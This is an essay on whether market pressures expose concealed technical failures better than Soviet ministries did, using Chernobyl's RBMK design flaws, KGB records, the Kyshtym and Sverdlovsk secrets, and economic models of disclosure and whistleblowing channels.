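# Do markets expose hidden technical failures better than Soviet-style ministries did?

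## Why might markets expose failures that a ministry can hide?

Organisations that build complicated and dangerous things sometimes hide defects they know about. Soviet officials knew of faults in the country's nuclear reactors for years before one exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, in April 1986. Among private companies, Volkswagen hid how much its diesel cars polluted, the blood-testing company Theranos hid how poorly its tests worked, and Boeing played down a flight-control system on its 737 MAX airliner that later contributed to two crashes. A familiar argument holds that companies still find it harder than ministries to keep such secrets, because a ministry answers only to the state, while a company has rivals, customers, investors and people who might sue it, some of whom can make money by finding out what it hides. The argument matters today because private companies train the most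 capable AI models.

A concealed technical failure is a defect or accident that people inside an organisation know about and keep from those it endangers or deceives. An undiscovered failure is one the organisation has not noticed. More testing helps with undiscovered failures but does little about concealed ones, because the people who know about them gain nothing by telling anyone. The distinction is not always clear in practice, since an organisation can deliberately avoid a test that would confirm a failure it suspects.

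### The claim

*Chernobyl Wasn't a Nuclear Disaster—It Was a Communist Disaster* (2026), published by the American libertarian magazine Reason for the accident's fortieth anniversary, makes a strong version of the argument. It blames central planning and totalitarian secrecy for the bad design and the operators' errors. Soviet planners made decisions far from the data they needed and from the consequences. Gosplan, the state planning agency, at first saw no need for nuclear power, changed its mind in the late 1960s and then hurried. The planners left out containment buildings, heavy shells that hold in radioactive material after an accident, because they would have raised the cost of a plant by 25 to 30 percent. Reason cites Russian researchers who wrote in 2025 that the leaders of the energy sector could either disrupt the five-year plan or give up the programme, and that they chose what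 was safe for officials.

That is a case against planning, but Reason does not explain how private ownership would have exposed the reactor's flaws. Anyone who wants to turn it into a case for markets has to add the mechanism. The full claim would be roughly that a private firm cannot hide a serious technical failure for long because enough outsiders profit from exposing it, while a ministry can because no outsider does.

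Reason quotes with approval two physicists, Shlyakhter and Wilson, who had studied the same accident much earlier and reached a different diagnosis. In *Chernobyl* (1992), they attributed it largely to secrecy. The plant's deputy chief engineer testified that he had not known of earlier accidents at reactors of the same type. Shlyakhter and Wilson argued that when an industry hides its accidents from its own engineers, each engineer can learn only from his own mistakes.

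The Soviet Union combined secrecy with state ownership, which makes it hard to say which of them did the damage. Several of Shlyakhter and Wilson's remarks help separate the two. They thought that bureaucrats in all countries like to hide incompetence behind secrecy. They also thought the Russian habit was much older than the Soviet state, and cited a late seventeenth-century letter by a British embassy official that complained of secrecy and travel restrictions. When it circulated in London in 1950, visitors to the Soviet Union recognised the description at once. Shlyakhter and Wilson also observed that the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, did more harm to public health than Chernobyl, and that the company was not yet bankrupt. They mentioned Bhopal to defend nuclear power, not to criticise markets, but the example is hard to reconcile with the idea that private owners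 bear the financial consequences of their disasters.

If Shlyakhter and Wilson are right, a private firm that can keep secrets is about as dangerous as a ministry that can, and private ownership reduces the danger only to the extent that it makes secrets harder to keep.

### Ministries and market channels

A Soviet industrial ministry ran the enterprises in one branch of the economy. Gosplan set the ministry's targets, the ministry divided them among its enterprises, and a director's bonus and career depended on meeting them. This is a plan hierarchy, a chain of enterprises, ministries and planners in which superiors judge each level by the targets they set for it and each level reports only upward. A director who reported a serious defect was giving evidence against himself to a superior whose own target depended on that director's output. The ministry could also keep information from reaching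 outsiders. In 1985, according to Reason, the minister of power and electrification ruled that information about the energy industry's harm to workers, the public or the environment was unfit for publication or broadcast.

Market discipline is the pressure that rivals, customers, investors and private plaintiffs put on a firm, each for their own gain. Markets are supposed to provide four channels that a ministry lacks, where a channel is any route by which a hidden failure becomes public.

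Rivals can buy a product, take it apart, test it and tell customers what is wrong with it. This works best when the flaw can be detected in the product and the rival's own product does not have it.

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. A short seller who sells a borrowed share at 100 and buys it back at 60 after bad news keeps 40, less fees. Short sellers therefore have a direct reason to look for bad news and, once they have sold the borrowed shares, to publish it.

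Securities disclosure laws require companies that sell shares or have publicly traded shares to tell investors much of what is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would consider it. A deadly flaw may not be material if its financial effect is small compared with a large company's revenue.

Lawsuits can expose failures through discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testify. No private party outside a lawsuit can force a firm to disclose its internal memos. But a plaintiff needs a grievance before suing, and that is often an injury.

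Other ways of exposing failures depend less on markets. Where the state allows it, a whistleblower (an insider who reports wrongdoing), a journalist or a regulator can expose failures in a state enterprise as well as in a private one. These channels matter most to third parties, people harmed by a product who neither buy from the firm nor invest in it and so cannot punish it by withdrawing their money. An example is someone who lives beside a busy road and breathes diesel exhaust.

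### Scattered knowledge and certain rescue

The best-known argument that planners cannot know enough is Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is always scattered among people who know particular circumstances, such as a half-idle machine, a surplus stock or an unused skill. A central authority has to work from statistics, which lump together items that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter to a particular decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, using prices to learn what he needs to know about the wider economy. For example, when a source of tin fails, the price rises and thousands of users economise without knowing the cause.

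Hayek's argument fits some technical failures well. Knowledge of a bad weld or a valve that sticks in cold weather is local and would be lost in a ministry's quarterly figures. But Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position when the knowledge is scientific, as reactor physics is. He also says little about concealment, because the people on the spot in his account have no wish to hide anything. In his tin example, users can act sensibly without knowing why the price rose, but a passenger deciding whether to board an aircraft needs to know what is wrong with it, and she can't learn that from a dip in the maker's share price.

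Prices also reflect only what somebody trades on. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, starts from the premise that prices convey information because informed people trade, but that product quality is an important exception, since the seller may do better by keeping what he knows to himself.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai analysed the soft budget constraint in *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986). A firm has one when another institution, typically the state, will pay for what it spends beyond its earnings, through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The likelier the rescue seems, the softer the constraint, and the less the firm responds to prices. Customers who notice a bad product therefore cannot hurt its maker much. Guriev's *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* adds that the official supervising a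 failing state company prefers to keep it afloat and gamble on its recovery, because privatising it would mean recognising the loss and admitting his own failure. The official who ought to report the failure therefore has much the same motive to keep quiet as the manager he oversees.

However, a hard budget constraint also gives a firm more reason to hide its failures, because bad news can bankrupt it, whereas the state will always rescue a firm with a soft constraint. Kornai's argument gives a reason to expect that exposure hurts private firms more, but not that they will disclose failures voluntarily.

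### Chains and parallel outlets

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz studied how organisations are structured rather than who owns them. People who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and approve bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each level in turn approves it. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, several people decide independently and one approval is enough. Because a hierarchy approves fewer projects of every sort, the same people reject more good projects in a hierarchy and approve more bad ones in a polyarchy.

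Their model concerns projects, but the same arithmetic applies to bad news. Suppose five insiders know of a flaw, and each has an independent outlet, such as a newspaper, a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer, and a 30 percent chance of exposing it. The flaw stays hidden only if all five fail to expose it. The chance of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the flaw comes out 83 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the flaw is in a ministry, where a report has to pass five officials and each forwards it 70 percent of the time. The report arrives only if all five forward it, which also happens about 17 percent of the time.

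Each official in this example is more than twice as likely to report the flaw as each insider, yet news of it gets through about a fifth as often. Even when it does, it only reaches the minister, who may do nothing about it.

The parallel arrangement produces more false alarms. If each of five people has a 5 percent chance of wrongly denouncing a sound product, at least one will do so 23 percent of the time. A false report that needs all five to endorse it, at 5 percent each, would get through about three times in ten million. A society that makes exposure easy will have some needless recalls and unfairly ruined reputations.

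The larger weakness is the word "independent". Five newspapers that all rely on one engineer are one outlet, however many front pages they fill. Keep the five outlets, let each publish whatever its source supplies, and vary only the number of separate sources:

| Route | Calculation | Chance that the flaw gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Five outlets, five sources | 1 − 0.7⁵ | 83% |
| Five outlets, three sources | 1 − 0.7³ | 66% |
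| Five outlets, two sources | 1 − 0.7² | 51% |
| Five outlets, one source | 0.3 | 30% |
| One report, five officials | 0.7⁵ | 17% |

Insiders can also fall silent together, because they work under the same managers, sign the same confidentiality agreements and fear losing their jobs. Suppose half of all firms frighten their staff, so that each insider speaks up only 5 percent of the time, while in the other half each does so 55 percent of the time. The average is still 30 percent, but five insiders now expose the flaw in about 60 percent of cases instead of 83 percent. In the firms that frighten their staff, which presumably have the most to hide, they expose it in only 23 percent of cases.

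A ministry can add chains. A second inspectorate with its own five officials would raise the chance that a report arrives from 17 to 31 percent. Matching the five independent insiders would take ten such chains. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, discusses an engineering theorem that a perfectly reliable system can be built from unreliable parts. The proof requires infinitely many parts, and therefore infinite cost, and Sah did not think the theorem was of much use for organisations. The Soviet state did run a second line of reporting at Chernobyl, through informants for the KGB, the secret police, but that line also ended inside the state.

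A firm is also a hierarchy internally, rather than a polyarchy. An engineer's warning at a car maker passes up through managers much as it would in a ministry, and some of it is lost at each level. Any advantage markets have begins when someone can go outside the chain of command and profit from doing so, or at least survive it.

### When silence counts as bad news

Markets might expose failures even without a leak. If buyers assume that a silent firm is hiding a failure, a firm that has one gains nothing by staying silent.

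Grossman gives the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. He may state the number exactly, state it vaguely or say nothing, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven and charged more.

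In the general version, buyers would pay p₁ for quality q₁, p₂ for q₂ and so on, with p₁ < p₂ < p₃ and upward, and the seller can announce any set of qualities that includes the true one. A seller who announces "my quality is q₃, q₆ or q₇" cannot have q₇, because he would have earned more by saying so. By the same reasoning, he cannot have q₆. Buyers therefore pay p₃, the lowest price consistent with the statement, and the seller might as well tell the whole truth.

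Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data but cannot falsify them. No salesman accepts less than he would get by disclosing everything, and buyers who reason correctly do not overestimate the product on average. So no salesman can get more by concealing data than by disclosing all of it.

This argument depends surprisingly little on competition. Grossman thought the result fairly obvious where new sellers can enter freely, and he proved it for a monopolist. It requires buyers who can refuse to pay and statements that anyone can check. A Soviet household could not refuse its power station. Where a ministry forbids all news of accidents, people can't infer anything from a plant's silence, because good and bad plants are equally silent.

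The argument is also fragile outside Soviet conditions. Grossman assumes that checking a statement costs nothing and that sellers don't lie. When nobody can check a product's quality, he argues, the seller can guarantee it against breakdown, and buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than a full guarantee. Such a guarantee works for a car that stops running, but not for one that runs perfectly while poisoning pedestrians.

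Milgrom also explicitly assumed that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can detect that the seller is holding something back. He suggested how one might model a buyer who cannot do this, but left the work to others. He also examined a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The seller then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Someone who reads the best five of a hundred test results learns that the other ninety-five are no better than the fifth, but not that one of them describes a fatal defect.

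Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news, such as a forecast of the year's earnings, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. He argued that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager who withholds bad news looks the same to them as one who has no news.

A made-up example shows how much this protects firms that hide a flaw. Suppose a sound product is worth 100 and a flawed one nothing, one product in five is flawed, and half of all firms have run the test that would reveal the flaw. Firms with a good result announce it. Of every hundred firms, 60 stay silent, of which 50 never tested and 10 tested and found the flaw. Twenty of the 60 have flawed products, so buyers will pay 67 for a silent firm's product. A firm that knows its product is worthless can therefore still sell it for 67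 if it doesn't disclose the flaw. If buyers knew that nine firms in ten had run the test, they would pay a silent firm only 29. If they knew that all firms had, they would pay nothing, and Grossman's result would hold again.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same argument about a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and passes off bad ones as inconclusive by saying nothing, and he always withholds something. In Dye's model in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, some investors may find out whether the firm has received information, and the more likely they are to find out, the less the firm withholds. Financial markets do not necessarily correct for the silence. In the model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), if investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything, shares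 can trade above the cash flows investors should expect. If they are sure that he does, and disclosure is costly, shares trade below that level.

Outsiders can't easily tell a concealed failure from an undiscovered one, so a firm that hides a flaw relies on being able to claim it didn't know. Rules requiring firms to run particular tests and disclose that they ran them would make that claim much less believable, even if firms didn't have to publish the results.

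### When hiding pays

Managers who find a flaw can repair it or hide it. Suppose that the repair costs 100 and that exposure would cost the firm 400 in lost sales, damages and fines. The expected cost of hiding the flaw is 400 times the chance of exposure, so a firm that cares only about money will hide it when that chance is below 25 percent.

Because of bankruptcy, a firm with assets of 200 cannot lose more than 200, whatever the courts award. If repairing a flaw costs 100, the firm does better on average to hide it whenever the chance of exposure is below 50 percent. Raising the fine further above 200 makes no difference, because the firm could not pay the extra amount. If the repair costs more than 200, the firm does better to hide the flaw even when exposure is certain. A young company whose only product does not work is in roughly that position.

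Delay has a similar effect. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a loss of 400 that arrives in seven years is equivalent to a loss of about 205 today, which puts the threshold at 49 percent. A manager who expects to have left by then may discount the loss much more steeply.

With five independent insiders, exposure is 83 percent likely, which is above both thresholds, so both the rich firm and the poor one should repair the flaw. With a single source it is 30 percent likely, and only the rich firm should repair it. At 17 percent both hide it. Markets can therefore deter concealment without exposing anything, as long as managers believe that exposure is likely, will come soon and will cost them more than the repair. But the 400 includes only what somebody can make the firm pay, so it leaves out harm to third parties unless a court or a regulator makes the firm pay for it.

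### Comparing the cases

Judging actual concealments against the claim takes the same four tests for each.

1. Did the failure become public?
2. How long was the time to exposure, the time between the first documented inside knowledge and public knowledge?
3. Did serious harm come first?
4. Which channel brought the failure out?

The answer depends on what counts as the failure. The explosion at Chernobyl became known abroad within two days, after a worker's contaminated shoes set off radiation alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. The design faults behind it had been known within the state for much longer, but they were exposed only after the explosion. The same can happen when a crash reveals a defect that engineers had written about years earlier. Such exposure is weak evidence in favor of any system, because a large enough disaster becomes known under any form of ownership.

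Even careful answers will not give a fair comparison of how often markets and ministries hid failures, because more of the Soviet record is open. The Soviet state collapsed and its archives partly opened, so historians know of concealments that succeeded for decades, and Reason can quote secret KGB memos from 1973, 1978 and 1983 that warned of trouble at Chernobyl. The files of private industry have had no comparable opening. We know about Volkswagen, Theranos and Boeing because their secrets got out, but we don't know about companies that hid their flaws successfully.

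Suppose each system concealed 100 failures, and 20 in each became public at the time. Archives later reveal another 60 Soviet failures. A historian would then count 80 Soviet cases, a quarter of them exposed at the time, and 20 corporate cases, all of them exposed at the time. Markets would appear to expose failures at four times the Soviet rate, even though the true rate was 20% in both systems.

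Lawsuits and bankruptcies open some corporate files, but mostly those of firms already in trouble. Russian archives remain partly closed, so the Soviet count is also too low, by an unknown amount. The second test has the same problem. A failure that has stayed hidden for fifteen years has no time to exposure yet, so the average includes only known cases and is too short.

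## What did Soviet ministries hide, and who inside the state knew?

The best-documented Soviet case concerns the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. Two ministries shared responsibility for it. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a cover name for the nuclear weapons ministry, oversaw the design and ran the first plant, near Leningrad. Under it, a design institute served as chief designer and the Kurchatov Institute as scientific manager. The Ministry of Power and Electrification ran the Chernobyl plant. Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of Medium Machine Building, so the inspectors answered to the same minister as the designers.

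The fullest technical account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They wrote it to correct their own 1986 account, which relied on a Soviet delegation that blamed the operators almost entirely. They also included the findings of a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, which in 1991 compared the reactor's design documents with the safety rules in force when the ministries approved them.

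### Two flaws in one reactor

A reactor keeps its chain reaction going by slowing neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. In most Western reactors, water both slows the neutrons and cools the fuel, so if the water boils away, the reaction dies down. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, while water cools the fuel and absorbs some neutrons. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer, which leaves more to split uranium, so the power rises and more water boils. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and this feedback the positive void effect.

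Physicists measure the void effect in units of β, the small share of neutrons that emerge seconds after the uranium splits rather than at once. These late neutrons make the reaction slow enough to control. If steam adds more than one β, the reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply within a second. In a freshly fuelled RBMK the void effect was slightly negative. It grew as the fuel aged and operators removed the extra absorbers that came with the first load. According to Shteynberg's commission, engineers measured it from 1973, and the readings rose to +5.1β at Leningrad and to +4.9β and +5.3β at the first two Chernobyl units. If the effect was proportional to the amount of steam, turning another fifth of the cooling water into steam would have been enough for a runaway, unless the hotter fuel slowed the reaction enough to prevent it. The commission attributed the high values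 to a wish to burn each load of fuel for longer, which made the electricity cheaper.

The second flaw was in the control rods. Operators slow an RBMK by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core from above, and in an emergency they lower all of them, which engineers call a scram. A length of graphite hung below each absorber to keep water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite, out of the channel while the absorber was up. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up before the absorber arrived. This is called the positive scram effect. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

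The effect of a scram, or emergency shutdown, depended on how many control rods were already partly in the core. Calculations made after the accident showed that with the equivalent of 30 rods inserted, a scram slowed the reaction sharply. With 15, it slowed the reaction only weakly for the first six seconds, and with seven, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. Shlyakhter and Wilson report that the equivalent of seven rods was in the core on the night of the explosion.

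The operators had put the reactor in that state. They ran a test at well below the planned power, and the IAEA's advisers still condemned the way they changed the procedure on the spot. But the operators pressed the emergency button to shut the reactor down, and the advisers thought the falling control rods were the most likely final cause of its destruction. The advisers added that nobody might ever know for certain.

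### Leningrad, 1975

The first serious warning came on 30 November 1975, at Leningrad's first unit. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the accident, mostly from memoirs. An operator disconnected the wrong turbine generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor that has just stopped fills with xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, and is very hard to restart for a day or two. The crew restarted it anyway by pulling out nearly all the rods, because a stoppage would have reduced the plant's output and might have cost them their bonuses. Only one small region of the core revived, around channel 13-33. It overheated, the channel burst, and workers later had to remove close to a hundred leaking fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

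Officially, a manufacturing defect in the channel was to blame, but Medium Machine Building's own specialists knew better. In May 1976, according to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, a ministry commission concluded that the void effect was an unsolved problem and that the reactor had no means of stopping the reaction fast enough to offset it. The Kurchatov Institute wanted a second, faster emergency system, but Chernobyl's fourth unit still did not have one when it exploded ten years later.

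The ministry did make smaller changes. It switched to fuel richer in uranium-235, added an automatic system to even out the power across the core, and required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods inserted. The richer fuel did not eliminate the void effect, which approached +5β again once the fuel had burned for as long as the fuel in unit 4 had by April 1986. The plants received the 15-rod rule without the reason for it. The IAEA's advisers found that operators believed they needed the rods to spread the power evenly. The operators did not know that withdrawing too many made the void effect stronger and crippled the emergency system.

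The Ministry of Power, which was about to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl, learned even less. Medium Machine Building kept the Ministry of Power's representatives out of the inquiry and would not let them see the papers. Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl engineer training at Leningrad, came to the control room the next day but could not read the shift log, because the director had forbidden his staff to share it with Ministry of Power employees. On 1 December, one day after the accident, the Soviet government approved the technical design of Chernobyl's third and fourth units.

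Accounts conflict on what people living nearby were told. Digges reports in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant*, written for the environmental group Bellona, that radio and television told residents to stay indoors. Yusov and colleagues cite an engineer on the shift who recalled that nobody notified the population. Memoirs can't settle the question, since they were written decades later by people who also dispute who was at fault, and the authorities have never published the commission's findings. But the memoirs and the documents seen by Shteynberg's commission agree on the main point, that the managers of other RBMK plants did not learn the real cause.

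### Chernobyl, 1982 and 1983

On 9 September 1982, operators were restarting Chernobyl's first unit after an overhaul when one of the reactor's 1,640 fuel channels ruptured at 20 percent power. The next day, the Kyiv branch of the KGB reported the wet graphite and broken channel to its superiors in Moscow and Kyiv. It expected a repair within five days and said the plant's rooms were not highly contaminated (Wilson Center, *Report of KGB’s Governance about the Emergency Stop of Chernobyl*, 1982). A deputy head of the Ukrainian KGB ordered daily monitoring and asked for the reports to be sent to him.

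That reassurance proved wrong. Promote Ukraine's *Secret KGB documents on Chornobyl disaster made public* describes a significant release of radioactive substances in the same accident, and a KGB report that ended by noting measures against "panic and provocative rumours". The public learned nothing about the accident, and according to the IAEA, the lessons of Leningrad in 1975 and Chernobyl in 1982 led to at most very limited changes in the design and operating practice.

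The scram effect is the clearest case, because engineers measured and documented it. They found it in November and December 1983 while starting up two new reactors, Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl 4, which later exploded. They proposed redesigning the rods to remove the column of water at the bottom and, until then, limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous and expected closer analysis to reveal other dangerous situations.

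The chief designer told other organisations and every RBMK plant about the finding. He announced that he would restrict the full withdrawal of rods and that design changes would follow, but neither happened. One of his proposals would have allowed no more than 150 rods to be fully withdrawn and kept the rest at least half a metre in the core. Shteynberg's commission noted that operators could have obeyed this limit and still have had the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core, so it might not have saved unit 4. The commission also found an earlier proposal, dated February 1977, to counter the effect with short rods that would enter from below during a scram. Most plants, including unit 4, had never adopted it.

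The remedies were not hard to find once the authorities had a reason to use them. Within six weeks of the explosion, they had announced that all but the shortened rods would stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core and that the minimum would rise from 15 rods to 30. Later they added a fast emergency system that worked in two and a half seconds.

Shteynberg's commission thought the designers knew of the flaws they were keeping quiet but had never calculated how bad the consequences could be. Their early calculations had suggested that an RBMK that lost all its cooling water would shut itself down. New calculations in 1980 and 1985 showed a large surge instead, and the commission partly blamed outdated computers for the delay. Many specialists also believed that the conditions in which the scram effect would matter could never arise.

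Sonja Schmid, a historian of the Soviet nuclear industry, is wary of explaining the disaster by any one cause. In the East European Film Bulletin's *Sonja Schmid on Chernobyl* (2016), she argues that every technology has defects and that operators learn to work around them, at American plants as well as Soviet ones. Her earlier article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Schmid (2011), argues that what the industry regards as "safe enough" depends on its institutions and its period. This is a fair warning against judging the records with hindsight. But operators can only work around a defect they have heard of. The designers knew that a scram could briefly raise the power and the operators did not, so the defect was concealed, even if the designers sincerely thought it harmless. The scale of the disaster it could cause was closer to undiscovered than concealed.

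### What the KGB reported

The KGB had informants on building sites and in research institutes, so it did not have to rely on what managers chose to report. Belsat's *Charnobyl was accident waiting to happen from very start* describes 32 declassified documents on faults in the Chernobyl plant's construction, some based entirely on what informants working there told their handlers. The warnings began in 1973, a year after building started.

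At least one warning reached the top of the Communist Party. In February 1979 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, wrote to the Party's Central Committee about construction flaws in Chernobyl's second unit, and the Committee filed the memo away. According to the summary in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl* (1979), pillars were up to 150 millimetres out of line, the concrete had gaps, and a deputy director had ordered workers to bury damaged waterproofing.

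The best-known document is *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (Samoilov, 1983), which a KGB officer in Moscow wrote in May 1983. He called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants "the most dangerous" in the country. He described how a broken main pipe could drain a reactor's coolant in 10 to 25 seconds, and recalled a 1982 cable fire at the Armenian plant, when panicking staff left their posts. His concerns were different from the problems that destroyed unit 4 at Chernobyl. He objected that the older reactors had no emergency cooling and no protective shell, and among Chernobyl's units he listed only the first two. He did not mention the void effect or the control rods, which engineers did not test at Ignalina until six months later.

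A July 1984 note, *Information about an Interview with Trusted Individual "Zh. V.A."* (Nikifiorov, 1984), records a conversation with a specialist at a nuclear research institute. The specialist reported leaks at Chernobyl and Kursk where zirconium tubes met steel pipes, a joint that occurs about 1,700 times in each reactor. Leningrad had a better version of the joint, but the factory could not make it quickly enough to meet its plan for launching new reactors. He still thought the country should keep building RBMKs because it could not build enough of the alternative.

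In 2021, Ukraine's Security Service released 35 more documents, including reports of problems at the plant in 1983, 1984 and 1985. Euromaidan Press' *Kremlin knew Chornobyl was an accident waiting to happen* (2021) states its conclusion in its title, but the 1983 and 1984 documents described above support a narrower one. The 1983 memo names no recipient, so it shows what a KGB officer in Moscow knew, not what the Kremlin knew. The informants reported defects they could see at work, in pillars, concrete and pipe joints. Fixing all of them would have improved the plant's construction but left its control rods unchanged. The most important information was in the correspondence of two design institutes.

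### Up, sideways and down

In one popular reading, information in the Soviet state passed up to superiors but not across to other agencies. The Leningrad accident fits this well, because the Ministry of Medium Machine Building understood the cause and hid it from another ministry that was about to operate the same type of reactor. The KGB's network fits well too, because it collected reports of defects from the lower levels of the industry and sent them to offices that did not run reactors.

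Bad news moved up the Soviet hierarchy, and sometimes across at the top, but seldom came back down. The chief designer told every RBMK plant about the scram effect, and Chornobyl NPP confirms that the managers of all of them knew. The plant has an interest in blaming the designers, but this admission implicates its own managers. The operators, who would have to press the scram button, never heard about the effect.

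The Soviet record also shows a weakness in the earlier comparison of a chain of five officials with five independent outlets, which assumes that the ministry fails because someone along the chain drops the report. In the Chernobyl case, several reports got through. The Central Committee read about the concrete, the Ukrainian KGB followed the 1982 repair day by day, and the chief designer himself announced the flaw in his rods. None of them had to act, and acting would have meant stopping reactors that the plan depended on. Soviet experts wrote in 1991 that bonuses and penalties at most plants encouraged staff to put the plan before safety whenever the two conflicted. The safety inspectors did not counter this pressure, because for most of this period they belonged to the designers' ministry.

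### After the explosion

Officials continued to hide the flaws after unit 4 exploded. In May 1986, a government commission blamed the plant's managers, the two ministries, the safety regulator and the reactor's design. The authorities published only the part about the managers. In August, the Soviet delegation to the IAEA in Vienna released an unusual amount of data, including the configuration of the control rods just before the accident, but did not disclose the design defect that caused the scram effect.

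Foreign analysts found the defect anyway. Some who tried to reproduce the explosion from the Vienna figures could not get the power to rise as fast as the Soviet scientists said it had. They looked for another cause and identified the scram effect. They could do this only because the state had published some figures. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987.

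According to Shlyakhter and Wilson, the authorities declared the Vienna report secret inside the Soviet Union, so Americans knew more about the Chernobyl accident than the people living near it. On orders from above, a delegate had already removed about six pages from the report on contamination around 100 kilometres north-east of the plant. The KGB often locked up doctors' Geiger counters. Valerii Legasov, who led the delegation, defended the days of silence towards Kyiv by saying that officials should not confuse the public with something they did not yet understand themselves.

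The ministries could not hide the Chernobyl accident itself, because the wind carried radioactive material abroad. On the morning of 28 April, alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant north of Stockholm, where staff at first suspected a leak of their own. Other Swedish stations found the same contamination, and the wind direction suggested it came from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow but got no confirmation. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a statement about the accident that was a few sentences long.

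On 27 March 1986, a month before the explosion, the Ukrainian writers' weekly *Literaturna Ukraina* published an article by Lyubov Kovalevska, a journalist in Pripyat, the town built for the plant's workers. She described defective materials, missed deliveries and poor organisation at the site, where builders were working on a fifth unit. Her article shows that Soviet journalists had some room to criticise shoddy work and bad suppliers. She did not discuss the reactor's design, which she had no way of knowing about, and the article came too late to change much before the explosion.

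### Two older secrets

Accidents that stayed within the country's borders were easier to hide. On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium works near Kyshtym, in the Urals, after its cooling failed. The authorities evacuated thousands of people over the following months without telling the country why. The biologist Zhores Medvedev, by then an exile in London, mentioned the disaster in the British magazine *New Scientist* in November 1976. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. Medvedev then searched Soviet scientific journals and found many papers on how radioactive strontium and caesium spread through lakes, plants and animals, but no explanation in them of where so much of it had come from. The CIA had collected reports of the accident years earlier and kept them secret too. Soviet officials confirmed the accident only in 1989,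 under glasnost.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. Émigré newspapers carried rumours within months, and the American government raised its suspicions publicly in March 1980. But the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had looked into the outbreak for years, found the official story credible in the late 1980s. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the leak, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson's team then visited the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The team could also use tissue samples that local pathologists had hidden from the KGB.

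### The four tests

The table applies the four tests to each case. Where insiders learned of a flaw in stages, timing starts at the first clear written finding.

| Failure | Became public | Time to exposure | Serious harm first? | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | 1976, abroad | 19 years | Yes | An exile writing in a foreign magazine |
| Leningrad accident, 1975 | By 1991 | Up to 15 years | Radioactive release, probably with little effect on health | Soviet inquiry after Chernobyl |
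| Void effect, 1976 | By August 1986, abroad | About 10 years | Yes | The explosion, then the Soviet delegation in Vienna |
| Building faults at Chernobyl, 1979 | March 1986, in part | About 7 years | No | A local journalist |
| Sverdlovsk leak, 1979 | Suspected by 1980, admitted in 1992 | Under 1 year for the suspicion, 13 for the admission | Yes | Émigrés and a rival government, then Yeltsin |
| Chernobyl unit 1 accident, 1982 | By 1992 | Up to 10 years | Radioactive release of unclear size | Inquiries after the 1986 explosion |
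| Scram effect, 1983 | By 1987, abroad | Under 4 years | Yes | Foreign analysts |
| Chernobyl explosion, 1986 | Within 2 days | 2 days | Yes | A Swedish power plant |

The building faults are the only failure that anybody exposed before it did serious harm, and counting them this way is generous, because Andropov and Kovalevska were writing about different units. They also embarrassed the ministries least. The times are rough, and those for the 1975 and 1982 accidents are upper limits based on when accounts of them appeared in print.

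Nobody in the last column stood to profit from the exposure as a short seller or a plaintiff would. Most were beyond the reach of the Soviet police, and several needed luck. No ministry could switch off Sweden's detectors, but Yusov and colleagues write that fallout from Leningrad also reached Scandinavia in 1975, and the cause of that accident stayed secret for years. Foreign instruments could detect a release as large as Chernobyl's after it happened, but not a flaw in the design of a control rod.

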